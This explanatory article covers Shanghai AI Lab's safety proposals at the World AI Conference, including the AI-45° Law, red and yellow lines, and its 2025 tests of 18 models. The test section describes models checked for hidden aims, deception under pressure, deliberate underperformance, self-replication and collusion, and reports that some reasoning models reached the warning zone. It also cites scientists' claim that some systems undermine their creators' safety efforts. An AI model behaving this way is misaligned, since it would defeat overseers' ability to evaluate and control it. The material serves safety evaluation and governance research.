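# Shanghai AI Laboratory's leaders at the World AI Conference's safety and governance forums, 2023–2025

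## The laboratory, its leaders and the conference up to 2023

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, usually shortened to Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed research institute that trains large AI models and works on making them safe. The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a yearly trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai, hosted by the city government and several national ministries. The laboratory made its public debut at the conference in 2020, and its directors have regularly spoken there. From 2024 they spoke there about AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) and governance (what rules governments and developers should adopt for them).

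### A public institute that trains models

Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the closing day of that year's conference. According to China Daily (2020), he did so at a signing ceremony for investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, including projects from Baidu and Huawei. So the city introduced the laboratory as part of an industrial programme, and nothing at the ceremony suggested a focus on safety.

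Shanghai AI Laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute". "New-type" is an official Chinese category for research bodies outside the older system of universities and state academies, with freer rules on hiring and money. It is less clear who funds the laboratory and which authority supervises it. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reports giving long-term funding to new-type institutes that carry out strategic tasks. The laboratory fits that description, which suggests that it receives this funding, but no budget figure confirms it. Its standing with the state is clearer. Fan and Jiang (2026) count it among China's national "strategic" forces in science and technology in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, an interview with the laboratory's director for the Shanghai news site The Paper.

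Its best-known products are the Intern models (书生, "scholar", in Chinese), which include InternLM, a language model similar to ChatGPT. It also builds scientific models such as Fengwu, which forecasts the weather. Ouyang Wanli, a leading scientist at the laboratory who heads the work on Fengwu, explained in an interview with Xinmin Evening News (2024) why it wants both kinds. He argued that Chinese developers who only pursue bigger general models end up competing for chips and other resources, a contest that does not favour them. He prefers to combine a good general model with specialised ones. Using figurative scores, he said a base model scoring 80 points can reach 120 or even 200 in a particular field once researchers improve the data or algorithms for that field. This strategy makes the laboratory a developer with a stake in faster AI progress as well as a commentator on its dangers.

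The laboratory speaks on governance partly because it tests models, both its own and other people's. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from three Shanghai universities "red-teaming" well-known language models at the laboratory, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Algorithms search for and rewrite the trick questions, and experts from various disciplines then refine them. One question asks for the geography of the Azkaban Desert in central Africa, which does not exist. Another asks whether a woman three months pregnant may take cetirizine, an allergy drug. The article says that by August 2025 nearly a hundred large models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform, and the laboratory had given safety training to more than 200 companies in Shanghai. It had also led the creation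 of a centre for evaluating medical models, working with over 30 of the city's hospitals. Xinhua is the state news agency, and the article is celebratory and gives no results for any named model. Its figures are decent evidence that the laboratory does a lot of testing, but they don't show how safe the models turned out to be.

The answer is also partly political. The Xinhua writer describes the laboratory's young scientists as having a "mission" to present China's solutions to the world, and reports on meetings they attended in Venice and Singapore. A purely commercial developer would have less reason to take on that mission.

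The current director, Zhou Bowen, gives a more philosophical reason. Talking to Fan and Jiang at the 2026 conference, he separated the risks of AI as a tool from its risks as something that thinks. In his view, the danger of a tool depends on how people use it, since a tool that can break into computer networks can also repair the holes it finds. The limits of the risk from a thinking system are uncertain, and he compared such a system to a tiger cub that is charming when small and may turn on people once grown. He also argued that AI needs governing because even the best technical experts misjudge how technology and society affect each other. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, who predicted around 2015–2016 that radiologists would be out of work within five years and later admitted the mistake.

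### Tang Xiao'ou, Zhou Bowen and their colleagues

Tang Xiao'ou, the laboratory's director until his death, was a computer-vision scientist, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the founder of SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI companies. He also directed a sister institution, Pujiang Lab. He died on 15 December 2023, according to SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao'ou* (2023). He was 55. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023), he helped found the city's AI laboratories and often spoke at WAIC opening sessions.

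Tang ran a public laboratory while he was the largest shareholder of a private company, SenseTime. Zhang (2023) reported his stake as 20.6 percent in *SenseTime Sinks After Chinese AI Startup's Co-Founder, Biggest Shareholder Dies*. The laboratory and the company also released models together. These ties make it hard to separate the laboratory's research programme from SenseTime's in the early years.

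Zhou Bowen succeeded him and was in office by July 2024. Zhou's field is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Before joining the laboratory he held senior posts at IBM Research and the online retailer JD.com. He has also founded a start-up and holds a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In July 2026 he was still both director and chief scientist. In the interview that month he described a laboratory with a rather flat structure, in which young researchers in each field choose a committee from among themselves to set research directions, allocate resources and judge results. He said one doctoral student had pitched an idea and ended up leading a larger team than some senior researchers did.

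Three colleagues are important to the laboratory's safety and governance work. Qiao Yu is a leading scientist and assistant director, Wang Yingchun works at the governance research centre, and Shao Jing heads the large-model safety team.

### How the conference ranks its sessions

Much of the English-language record of WAIC's safety sessions comes from one organisation, Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, describes Concordia as a Beijing-based social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance, independent of any government or political group and without funding from them. Concordia also takes part in the events it reports. It has hosted a safety forum at WAIC since 2024, and in 2025 it wrote a risk-management framework jointly with Shanghai AI Lab. Its newsletters are detailed and usually separate what a speaker said from Concordia's interpretation.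 But Concordia has reasons to find the laboratory's safety work important, and few outsiders took notes at the same sessions.

WAIC began in 2018, when it drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries, according to Yuan's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). It now has so many sessions that knowing someone spoke there tells one very little without knowing the level of the session. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies three sessions of the 2025 conference as especially authoritative: the main forum, which in effect continued the opening ceremony and had the backing of several ministries, and two plenary sessions, one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety. Below these are more than a hundred smaller forums, hosted by government bodies, companies, universities and groups like Concordia itself. Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety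 or governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

A speaking slot in the main forum or a plenary therefore suggests that the organisers wanted the public and other governments to hear that speaker. A talk in one of the smaller forums mainly shows what that forum's host cares about. Neither kind of talk makes a speaker's proposal government policy.

Governance became more prominent at the conference in 2024. The conference took on a second name, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs joined the list of hosts. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) describes a new "1+3+10+X" format, with an opening ceremony that included a plenary session, three main forums (one of them on global governance), ten themed forums and an open-ended number of industry forums. A foreign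 ministry official was on the podium at that briefing, whereas the speakers a year earlier had all come from the city, its districts and the exhibition company.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the 2024 conference, and Concordia AI notes that nobody of such rank had attended before. Li had also spoken at the 2020 conference, as Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and already a Politburo member, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020). The conference's rise may partly reflect the career of Li, a former patron, but that cannot explain all of it, because President Xi Jinping addressed the opening in person in July 2026, as *江天骄:解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (Jiang, 2026) reports.

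Shi (2024), in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*, a journalist's account of the first day for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, points out that every WAIC had set aside a section for governance. The 2024 conference treated the subject at a higher level, with more sessions and people involved.

### The 2023 conference

The 2023 conference, held from 6 to 8 July, followed that older arrangement. Wu Jincheng, the city official who presented the plans, told reporters that it would have two plenary sessions, one on technological innovation and one on industrial development. The transcript from the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) lists governance below these, in forums on AI governance, the ethics of science and technology, and trustworthy AI. Wu promised an "inclusive, prudent, and innovation-friendly approach" and research results on the ethics and risks of large models.

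The 2023 WAIC was the first after the release of ChatGPT, and business dominated it. Exhibitors and developers presented more than 30 large models. Yang and Bai (2023) reported for state television in *2023世界人工智能大会闭幕 32个重大产业签约总额达288亿元* that companies had signed 32 industrial projects worth 28.8 billion yuan by the close.

Tang spoke at the opening ceremony, under the title "Hello, Shanghai". Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) introduces him as a professor from Hong Kong and an old friend of the conference, without mentioning his post at the laboratory. He discussed recent research by his team, which had just won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and had built a three-dimensional model of an entire city using a technique that reconstructs scenes from images. He finished with a line from a film about a schoolteacher, telling the city that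 meeting it had made these his best years. Huanqiu's summary contains no remark by him on safety or regulation. At the same ceremony, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a conversation with the founder of the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful.

The laboratory's own contribution that week was a set of models. The Intern family was among the innovations shown at the opening and again at the conference's West Bund site, where SenseTime presented an upgraded version developed with the laboratory and several universities. City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (2023) repeated the claim that InternLM had beaten ChatGPT in 35 assessments, and listed the city-scale model, apparently the one Tang had described, in the same release. The article does not mention any safety testing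 of the new models.

A centre for testing and verifying large models was also launched at the opening ceremony, which sounds closer to the laboratory's later safety work. But Huanqiu named no founding members for it, and such a centre may test performance as much as safety.

Other institutions released documents on ethics and risk. Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) reported that Tongji University, also in Shanghai, presented ethical guidelines for large models and a risk assessment at a forum on the "intelligent society". The university also released a white paper with Baidu on legal responsibility for self-driving cars. Yang and Bai list a draft pledge of self-discipline on the ethics of generative AI among the conference's results. Crossmodal Learning's *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023) announced a plenary talk on the prospects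 of general AI and its "challenges of safety and ethics". The speaker was a roboticist from outside the laboratory.

None of these accounts mentions a proposal on safety or governance by Tang, Qiao, Wang or a colleague in 2023. That is weak evidence that they made none, because the press wrote about the opening ceremony, the products and the contracts, and a talk by Wang or Qiao in a smaller forum could easily have gone unreported. Concordia AI was not yet covering the conference. Its newsletter started later that summer, and the first issue, which reviews the preceding three months, does not mention WAIC. The safety forum it describes from that June was part of the Beijing Academy of AI's conference and had speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The best-supported facts about Shanghai AI Lab at WAIC 2023 are that its director talked about computer vision at the opening ceremony and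 that its new models were displayed there.

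## Zhou Bowen's 2024 proposal that safety keep pace with capability

Zhou Bowen, Tang's successor, spoke about safety at WAIC's opening plenary on 4 July 2024, a year after Tang's talk on computer vision at the same conference. The city issued the Shanghai Declaration that day. Zhou proposed that over the long run AI systems should become safer at the same rate as they become more capable. He called this principle the AI-45° Law because equal progress in both traces a 45° line on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis.

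### The keynote

Xinmin Evening News printed the fullest account of the speech that same day. Zhou began with the public's worries, which he listed as data leaks and copyright, deliberate misuse such as forgery, bias, jobs, and finally loss of human control, which he presented as a plot from science fiction films. He said these risks had begun to show but were still mostly potential. He also cited the May 2023 open letter in which hundreds of scientists and public figures asked the world to treat AI risk as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

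Zhou's chart showed capability growing exponentially on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis he placed the usual safety techniques, such as red-teaming, safety labels, tests and guardrails (filters around a finished model that block harmful requests or answers). He complained that these were scattered and that developers added them after the fact. He called the resulting development 跛脚, meaning lopsided or, more literally, "limping". He blamed unequal investment, saying that safety research was less systematic than capability research and had fewer talented people, less commercial pull and less computing power.

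China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes Zhou as putting safety's share of investment at only 1 percent, but gives no source for the number. The figure does not appear in Xinmin's account of the keynote, so he may have used it elsewhere that week. The nearest published estimate is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) that the journal Science published six weeks before the conference. It puts safety at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. The share of money may be very different, because a single technical report can follow from enormous spending. OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both safety and security, and China Daily translated it as "security", so Zhou's 1 percent may or may not include work such as protecting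 models from hackers. The number is a reasonable way of saying "very little", but it is too uncertain to use in a calculation.

Under Zhou's proposal, development could leave the 45° line temporarily but should not stay below it for long. It should not stay above the line for long either, because that would hold back progress and industrial use. This upper limit is unusual because safety proposals normally set only a minimum. In the same speech, though, Zhou said he was looking for a technical approach that puts safety first.

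The 45° could describe where AI stands or which way it is moving. Suppose, for illustration, that capability stands at 60 and safety at 20 on an agreed scale. If both gain 10 points a year, they are moving at exactly 45°, but the gap stays at 40 points. Zhou's complaint was that safety is already far behind, so the rule only helps if he meant position. Developers would then have to improve safety faster than capability, probably for years, to get back to the line.

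Zhou gave a second talk that day, at the conference's forum on scientific frontiers, on how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at a human level or above. In *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, Zheng (2024) reports that he argued for combining general ability with specialist skill. He thought the most valuable models would beat 90 percent of professionals in a field while remaining broadly capable, and one advantage he saw in such models was that they could begin improving themselves earlier. Self-improvement is also among the abilities safety researchers fear most, and a speaker raised it at a forum the next day.

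### The laboratory's speakers at Concordia's forum

Four people from the laboratory spoke at Concordia AI's Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July. Concordia AI's summary (2024) gives each of them only a few lines, so it records their positions more than their arguments.

Shao Jing expected the risks to grow in specific domains, such as scientists' use of AI in their own disciplines. This concern applies directly to her employer, which has specialised scientific models. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, on the same panel, was more worried about systems that copy and improve themselves without human involvement. The panel agreed that existing alignment methods (training a model to act as people intend) could not ensure that models were safe.

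Qiao Yu described the laboratory's own tests, including datasets for models that handle both images and text, and its part in drafting a Chinese standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI. He said that understanding of the risks of large models was still limited and that researchers needed more rigorous tools to assess them. This is a problem for the AI-45° Law, because checking whether safety is keeping pace requires the kind of test that Qiao found inadequate.

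Wang Yingchun expressed the law as a ratio, saying that capabilities and safety measures should advance at roughly 1:1. Other speakers talked about budgets instead. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wanted 10 percent of AI research and development to go to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who shared Wang's panel, supported one third.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists had already asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their budgets to safety, in a statement reproduced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Bengio and colleagues repeated the demand, and Zhang was one of their co-authors, so his 10 percent at the forum was well below what he had signed. They also described one third as comparable to what developers spend on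 capabilities. On that reading, Ji and Wang were closer than they sound, because a third for safety and a third for capabilities is 1:1. Wang's ratio, however, concerned progress rather than spending. An auditor could check a budget share, but Concordia's summary has nothing on how Wang would measure progress.

Closing the forum, Zhou warned that risks would increase as the technology approached what he called "SuperAI", and he listed disruption of society, malicious use and loss of control. Loss of control got more serious treatment here than in the plenary, where he had mentioned it in connection with films. The difference may be due to the audience, or just to different reporters summarising the two speeches. He also asked for a better balance of investment between capability and safety, so he seems to have wanted the law to cover money as well as results.

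### The position paper of December 2024

Five months later, Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou (2024) turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. They kept the 45° line as an ideal but did not require strict adherence to it. They wrote of capability and safety improving "at the same rate", which sounds more like a direction of travel than a position, so the ambiguity in the keynote remains.

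Their main addition was two kinds of threshold. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a developer who reaches it should suspend development or deployment. A yellow line is an early warning, at which the developer should strengthen safeguards and release the system only under controlled conditions. The idea of red lines came from a meeting in Beijing that March, where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others agreed on a set to prevent catastrophic risks, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports. Because a red line concerns how dangerous a system is in itself, a developer could stay on the 45° line, keeping safety in balance with capability, and still have to stop.

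The other half of the paper expands a scheme from the keynote, the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. Zhou had presented it as one possible technical route among several, and named it in tribute to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who sorted causal reasoning into three rungs. Pearl's lowest rung is association, such as observing that patients who take a certain drug recover more often. The middle rung is intervention, which means predicting what will happen if a doctor gives someone the drug. The top rung is counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

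Yang and colleagues sort safety techniques in a similar way:

- **Approximate alignment** makes a model behave acceptably without much insight into why it does so. The techniques here include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour.
- **Intervention** gives people finer control over the system. This layer contains reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, and a variant in which another AI does the rating. It also contains mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out which parts of a network produce which behaviour.
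- **Reflection** has the model examine its own conduct. It would keep revising its understanding of human values and use an internal model of the world to foresee what its actions will cause. Counterfactual interpretability, which asks what change would have led to a different output, belongs here too.

Yang and colleagues then describe five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The levels are ordered by how much people hand over to the system. A program that reads X-rays mainly needs trustworthy perception, while a group of AI agents running a project together would need all five. They expect safety to depend more on intervention and reflection than on approximate alignment as systems move up these levels.

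In his July keynote, Zhou put alignment with human preferences in the first stage, but the December paper put RLHF, the best-known method for it, in the second. This affects how advanced the field appears. Zhou told the plenary that current work was mostly on the first stage, with some attempts at the second. By December the four authors thought the state of the art had partly reached the third, thanks to o1, a new OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. o1 was a real change, but a company that did only RLHF would also have moved up a stage between July and December without changing its methods.

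Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises the ladder along similar lines. It finds little reason to put machine unlearning a layer below RLHF, since developers often do unlearning, like RLHF, by fine-tuning a model away from unwanted behaviour. It also questions whether counterfactual interpretability is an advance on mechanistic interpretability, since the former term usually refers to methods for older kinds of machine learning. It adds that some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), are more research goals than tools usable today. The essay concludes that the scheme identifies research areas that could help but gives no detailed plan for making AGI safe.

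This criticism is friendly, since the same author credits Zhou with backing one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. It also seems fair, at least if one takes the ladder as a plan. The ladder can still be useful for sorting a research programme even if a few items are misplaced.

### Whether anyone can measure the angle

Logogram's criticism doesn't address the 45° line itself, which has a more basic problem. An angle on a chart depends on the units of the axes. In an invented example, a developer's models gain 40 points on a capability scale and 10 points on a safety scale over two years. The slope is 10/40, an angle of about 14°, so safety has fallen far behind. If someone rescores safety in units a quarter of the size, the same 10 points become 40, the slope becomes 1 and the angle becomes 45°. The developer now meets the law, although its models are exactly as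 safe as before.

A score on a mathematics exam, for example, cannot be converted into the share of harmful requests a model refuses, whereas metres can be converted into kilometres because both measure length. Zhou said that capability was growing exponentially. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the choice of scale alone could also change the shape of the whole path.

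One way to define compliance is to measure both axes in money, which gives them a common unit. The law would then require developers to spend equally on safety and capability, a clear and demanding rule that is close to what Bengio and colleagues asked for. But equal spending may not produce equal progress, and Wang's version was about progress. Regulators could instead agree on one capability test and one safety test and fix the scales by convention. That could work for a while, though developers would soon train for the tests, and whoever set the scales would in effect decide where 45° lies.

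The laboratory has not published an angle for any model, as far as accounts of its work show. Xinhua Silk Road credits the AI-45° Law with several results by August 2025, including a platform for making models' reasoning more trustworthy and the use of formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) to check software. The article describes these results as the law moving from concept to practice, but gives no number for either axis.

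The best reply is that developers can use thresholds for specific dangers instead of the angle. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), nine months before Zhou's speech. It proposed that developers keep their protective measures ahead of their systems' dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure that users can't get that help and that nobody can steal the model and remove its restrictions. If the developer can't prevent the misuse, it holds the model back. If it can't prevent theft, it secures the model as well as it can and stops building others with that ability until its security improves. The developer needs no common unit for capability and safety, because it only has to judge whether the protection is enough for this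 particular danger.

METR illustrated the idea with a graph of protective measures against dangerous capabilities, which Logogram suggests may have influenced Zhou. The evidence is the graph's similarity to Zhou's proposal and the timing, which show only that such influence is possible.

The red and yellow lines in the December paper work in the same way, as do the thresholds in the risk framework that the laboratory published with Concordia in 2025. The reply therefore saves Zhou's broader position but makes the 45° line mostly unnecessary. It also removes the upper limit, since a threshold sets a minimum level of protection and allows more. The line still expresses a priority, that safety work should start early and grow along with capability. This is sensible advice for an industry that spends little on safety, even if nobody can calculate whether safety is keeping pace.

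Thresholds depend on good tests too. METR admitted that the science of such evaluations was very new and might not catch warning signs without constant false alarms. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show it lacks one, because the ability may appear under slightly different conditions. They concluded that decisions about red lines need large safety margins. Qiao, from the laboratory, had made much the same complaint about evaluations at the forum.

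### Zhou's comparison with mountain climbing

Zhou returned to the subject at the 2026 conference, telling Fan and Jiang that he now preferred to compare AI progress to climbing a mountain. People used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, he said. In his comparison, climbers must make sure that the ground under them is safe with every step up, without ignoring danger to reach the summit or standing still for the sake of safety.

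Much of this repeats Zhou's 2024 position. He still rejects both recklessness and a halt, and he still wants safety built in from the start. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that he had made that argument a month earlier in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, where he criticised companies for building models first and adding guardrails later. He had made nearly the same criticism of the techniques on his chart.

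Unlike the law, the climbing image has no ratio, since a foothold either bears a climber's weight or doesn't. This brings Zhou closer to METR's thresholds. The image is also stricter about timing, because the law allowed safety to lag for short periods, while a climber must test every step.

Neither difference settles what to do when the next foothold is bad. The December paper proposes suspending development at a red line. Zhou's remark about not standing still conflicts with this, unless he meant only that a pause should not become permanent. He was speaking to reporters and may not have weighed the phrase that carefully. His Tsinghua University page still listed the paper by Yang and colleagues among his selected publications in August 2026, so the climbing image looks like a new way to explain the AI-45° Law, and he has not withdrawn the red lines that came with it.

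## The 2025 conference: safety sessions, a risk framework and tests of 18 models

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing severe AI risks, along with tests of 18 well-known models against it. The tests applied the red and yellow lines from the lab's December 2024 paper. Zhou Bowen announced the framework at the World AI Conference, which ran from 26 to 28 July. An official from China's main economic planning agency praised his AI-45° Law there.

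### Zhou's panel and keynote

Zhou spoke at two of the three most authoritative sessions. In the main forum he joined a panel with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. Concordia AI counts this panel among the discussions that gave prominent attention to safety, but doesn't report what Zhou said.

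Concordia gives more detail on his keynote at the plenary on scientific frontiers. The laboratory organised that session with Shanghai's Xuhui district and an academic alliance, so his speaking there is weaker evidence of official backing than an invitation from a ministry would be. However, a vice minister of science and technology and one of Shanghai's vice mayors also gave speeches there.

Safety was a fairly small part of the session. According to the Xuhui district government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), the laboratory announced results in seven areas, including robotics, computing and platforms for scientific discovery, and only one of them was security technology. Zhou also spoke on stage with Geoffrey Hinton, whose other public speeches at the conference were largely about dangers such as loss of control.

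In the keynote, Zhou repeated that safety should improve along with capability, and proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that sorts AI systems by ability and sets a safety standard for each level. For example, a system at L4, which he called "Architect", can outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thought it would need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe. These capabilities sound like reflection, the top layer of his Causal Ladder.

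Like METR's thresholds, the scale doesn't need a common unit for safety and capability, but each level's standard still has to be testable. Examiners can compare a system with human experts, at least roughly. It is unclear how they would confirm that it reflects on its conduct, especially since a system that outperforms nearly every expert might also be good at faking reflection.

### The safety plenary and the Shanghai Consensus

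The third major session, on development and safety, was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised it. CnAISDA is a coalition of institutions that first appeared at the AI summit in France in February 2025, and it presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

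Huo Fupeng, director of an innovation policy centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, told the session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia describes this as the first time an official publicly confirmed that support. Huo also named the laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. His praise shows that people in an important ministry knew of the idea and were happy to present it to foreigners, but it did not make the law a policy. Concordia does not specify the laboratory's standing in the association in its account of the plenary.

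The plenary's most concrete result was a new version of the voluntary safety commitments for companies that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, collects and promotes. Five more companies had signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, bringing the total to 22. Signatories promise to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. A revised sixth commitment covers "frontier" risks without defining them, and a new seventh covers international exchange. Concordia's summary of the commitments mentions neither red lines nor any ratio between safety and capability, so Huo's praise for the AI-45° Law does not seem to have affected the document that companies signed at the same event.

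Research scientists from Shanghai AI Lab, whom Concordia does not name, signed a stronger statement that week, the Shanghai Consensus. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it at the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. The signatories, who included Hinton, Yao and Yoshua Bengio, asked developers of the most advanced systems to provide assurance that these are safe. They also called for red lines on AI behaviour that other countries can verify, and for investment in systems that are safe by design.

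Concordia held its own safety forum again in 2025. Four people from the laboratory had taken part in 2024, but Concordia's newsletter on the 2025 conference does not list the speakers, so it is unclear whether anyone from the laboratory took part that year.

### SafeWork and the risk framework

Zhou also announced SafeWork, a group of four safety projects, in his keynote. SafeWork-R1 is a model that reasons about text and images, and the laboratory gave it extra reinforcement learning aimed at safety. Its developers claim that this training produced "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities". SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models faster. SafeWork-V1 uses formal verification to check code written by AI agents. SafeWork-F1 is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia.

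The framework has six stages for developers. The developer identifies the severe risks its model might pose and sets thresholds for them. It then analyses the model, mostly by testing it, and evaluates the results against the thresholds. Next, it mitigates any risks the tests reveal. The governance stage covers who makes these decisions and who checks them.

The analysis has three parts, abbreviated E-T-C: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, the capability could be writing very persuasive messages. The threat source could be a fraudster, or the model itself if it pursues a goal its developer never intended. The environment could be a chat window that a company monitors for abuse, or an automated system that can message thousands of people unchecked. The model is equally capable in both environments but much more dangerous in the second.

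*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab's technical report on the tests, explains how this analysis produces red lines and yellow lines. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. A model that crosses neither line is in the green zone, where the developer may deploy it routinely but must keep monitoring it. The laboratory kept the duties from its December paper for the other two zones. In the yellow zone, the developer must control deployment and strengthen safeguards, and in the red zone it must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has reduced the risk enough.

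Because of the "and/or", a company could withdraw a red-zone model from the public but keep training it. That would do little good if the danger were that the model might escape or copy itself.

### Results for the 18 models

The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open models, which anyone can download, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The list did not include the laboratory's own Intern models, a strange omission for a developer that wants others to adopt this kind of testing.

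For each risk area, the laboratory ran one or more experiments and compared the results with the yellow and red lines. The comparison takes judgement, because the lines describe scenarios and outcomes while an experiment usually gives a score. In one kind of hacking exercise, for example, a model earns points by getting into a server and finding a hidden piece of text. Someone has to decide what score would show that the model could help with a real attack.

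| Risk area | What the experiments examined | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking exercises and attacks without human help | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Whether a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
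| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | How far a model shifts the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, and refusal of improper requests | Yellow not ruled out for most |
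| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud together | None assigned |

No model crossed a red line. This is somewhat reassuring about those models in mid-2025, but all 18 have long been superseded, and the result is not evidence about current models.

The biological and chemical results are the least certain. A model may know a lot about a dangerous subject without being much practical help to an attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and skill. The laboratory rightly left the question open, saying it would need detailed threat modelling (a study of how an attack might happen) before it could claim more. It was less cautious about hacking, where it reported that no model had crossed the yellow line. Bengio and colleagues' warning that tests can't reliably show a model lacks an ability applies there too.

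The label on the table's second row, "Uncontrolled AI research and development", is also misleading. The experiment tested models for hidden aims, not for the ability to build better AI by themselves, so a model could be rated green here and still be very good at AI research. The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because it considers collusion a systemic risk that depends on more than a single model's abilities.

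The persuasion results show how hard the yellow zone's rules can be to follow. Most of the 18 models, so at least ten, were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five of those in the yellow zone must have been open. Their developers were supposed to deploy them under controlled conditions, but anyone could already download these models and run them privately, and the developers could not recall them.

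The report also comes closest to measuring the AI-45° Law. Besides the risk experiments, Shanghai AI Lab gave the models standard tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and other general abilities, so it had scores for both axes of Zhou's chart. It found that newer models' safety scores were gradually declining for cyber offense, persuasion and collusion. If those models were also more capable, they were moving away from the 45° line in these areas. But a lower safety score on hacking may partly reflect greater skill at hacking, in which case the two axes partly measure the same thing.

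The laboratory's conclusions were less alarming than those of the Shanghai Consensus from the same week, whose signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The two assessments are compatible, since the laboratory put some reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication.

### Who set the thresholds, and whether they bind anyone

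The laboratory and Concordia wrote the framework, including its method for setting the lines. The laboratory then ran the tests and assigned the zones, and Concordia's technical staff contributed to the report. In a new field, the same people often set a standard and apply it, but an outsider who thinks a line is in the wrong place then has nobody independent to appeal to.

The two organisations call the framework a guideline for developers, and it gives the organisations no power over Alibaba or OpenAI. Many leading developers have published similar documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as voluntary and notes that they define risk levels and thresholds differently. A model considered too risky to release under one framework might therefore be acceptable under another.

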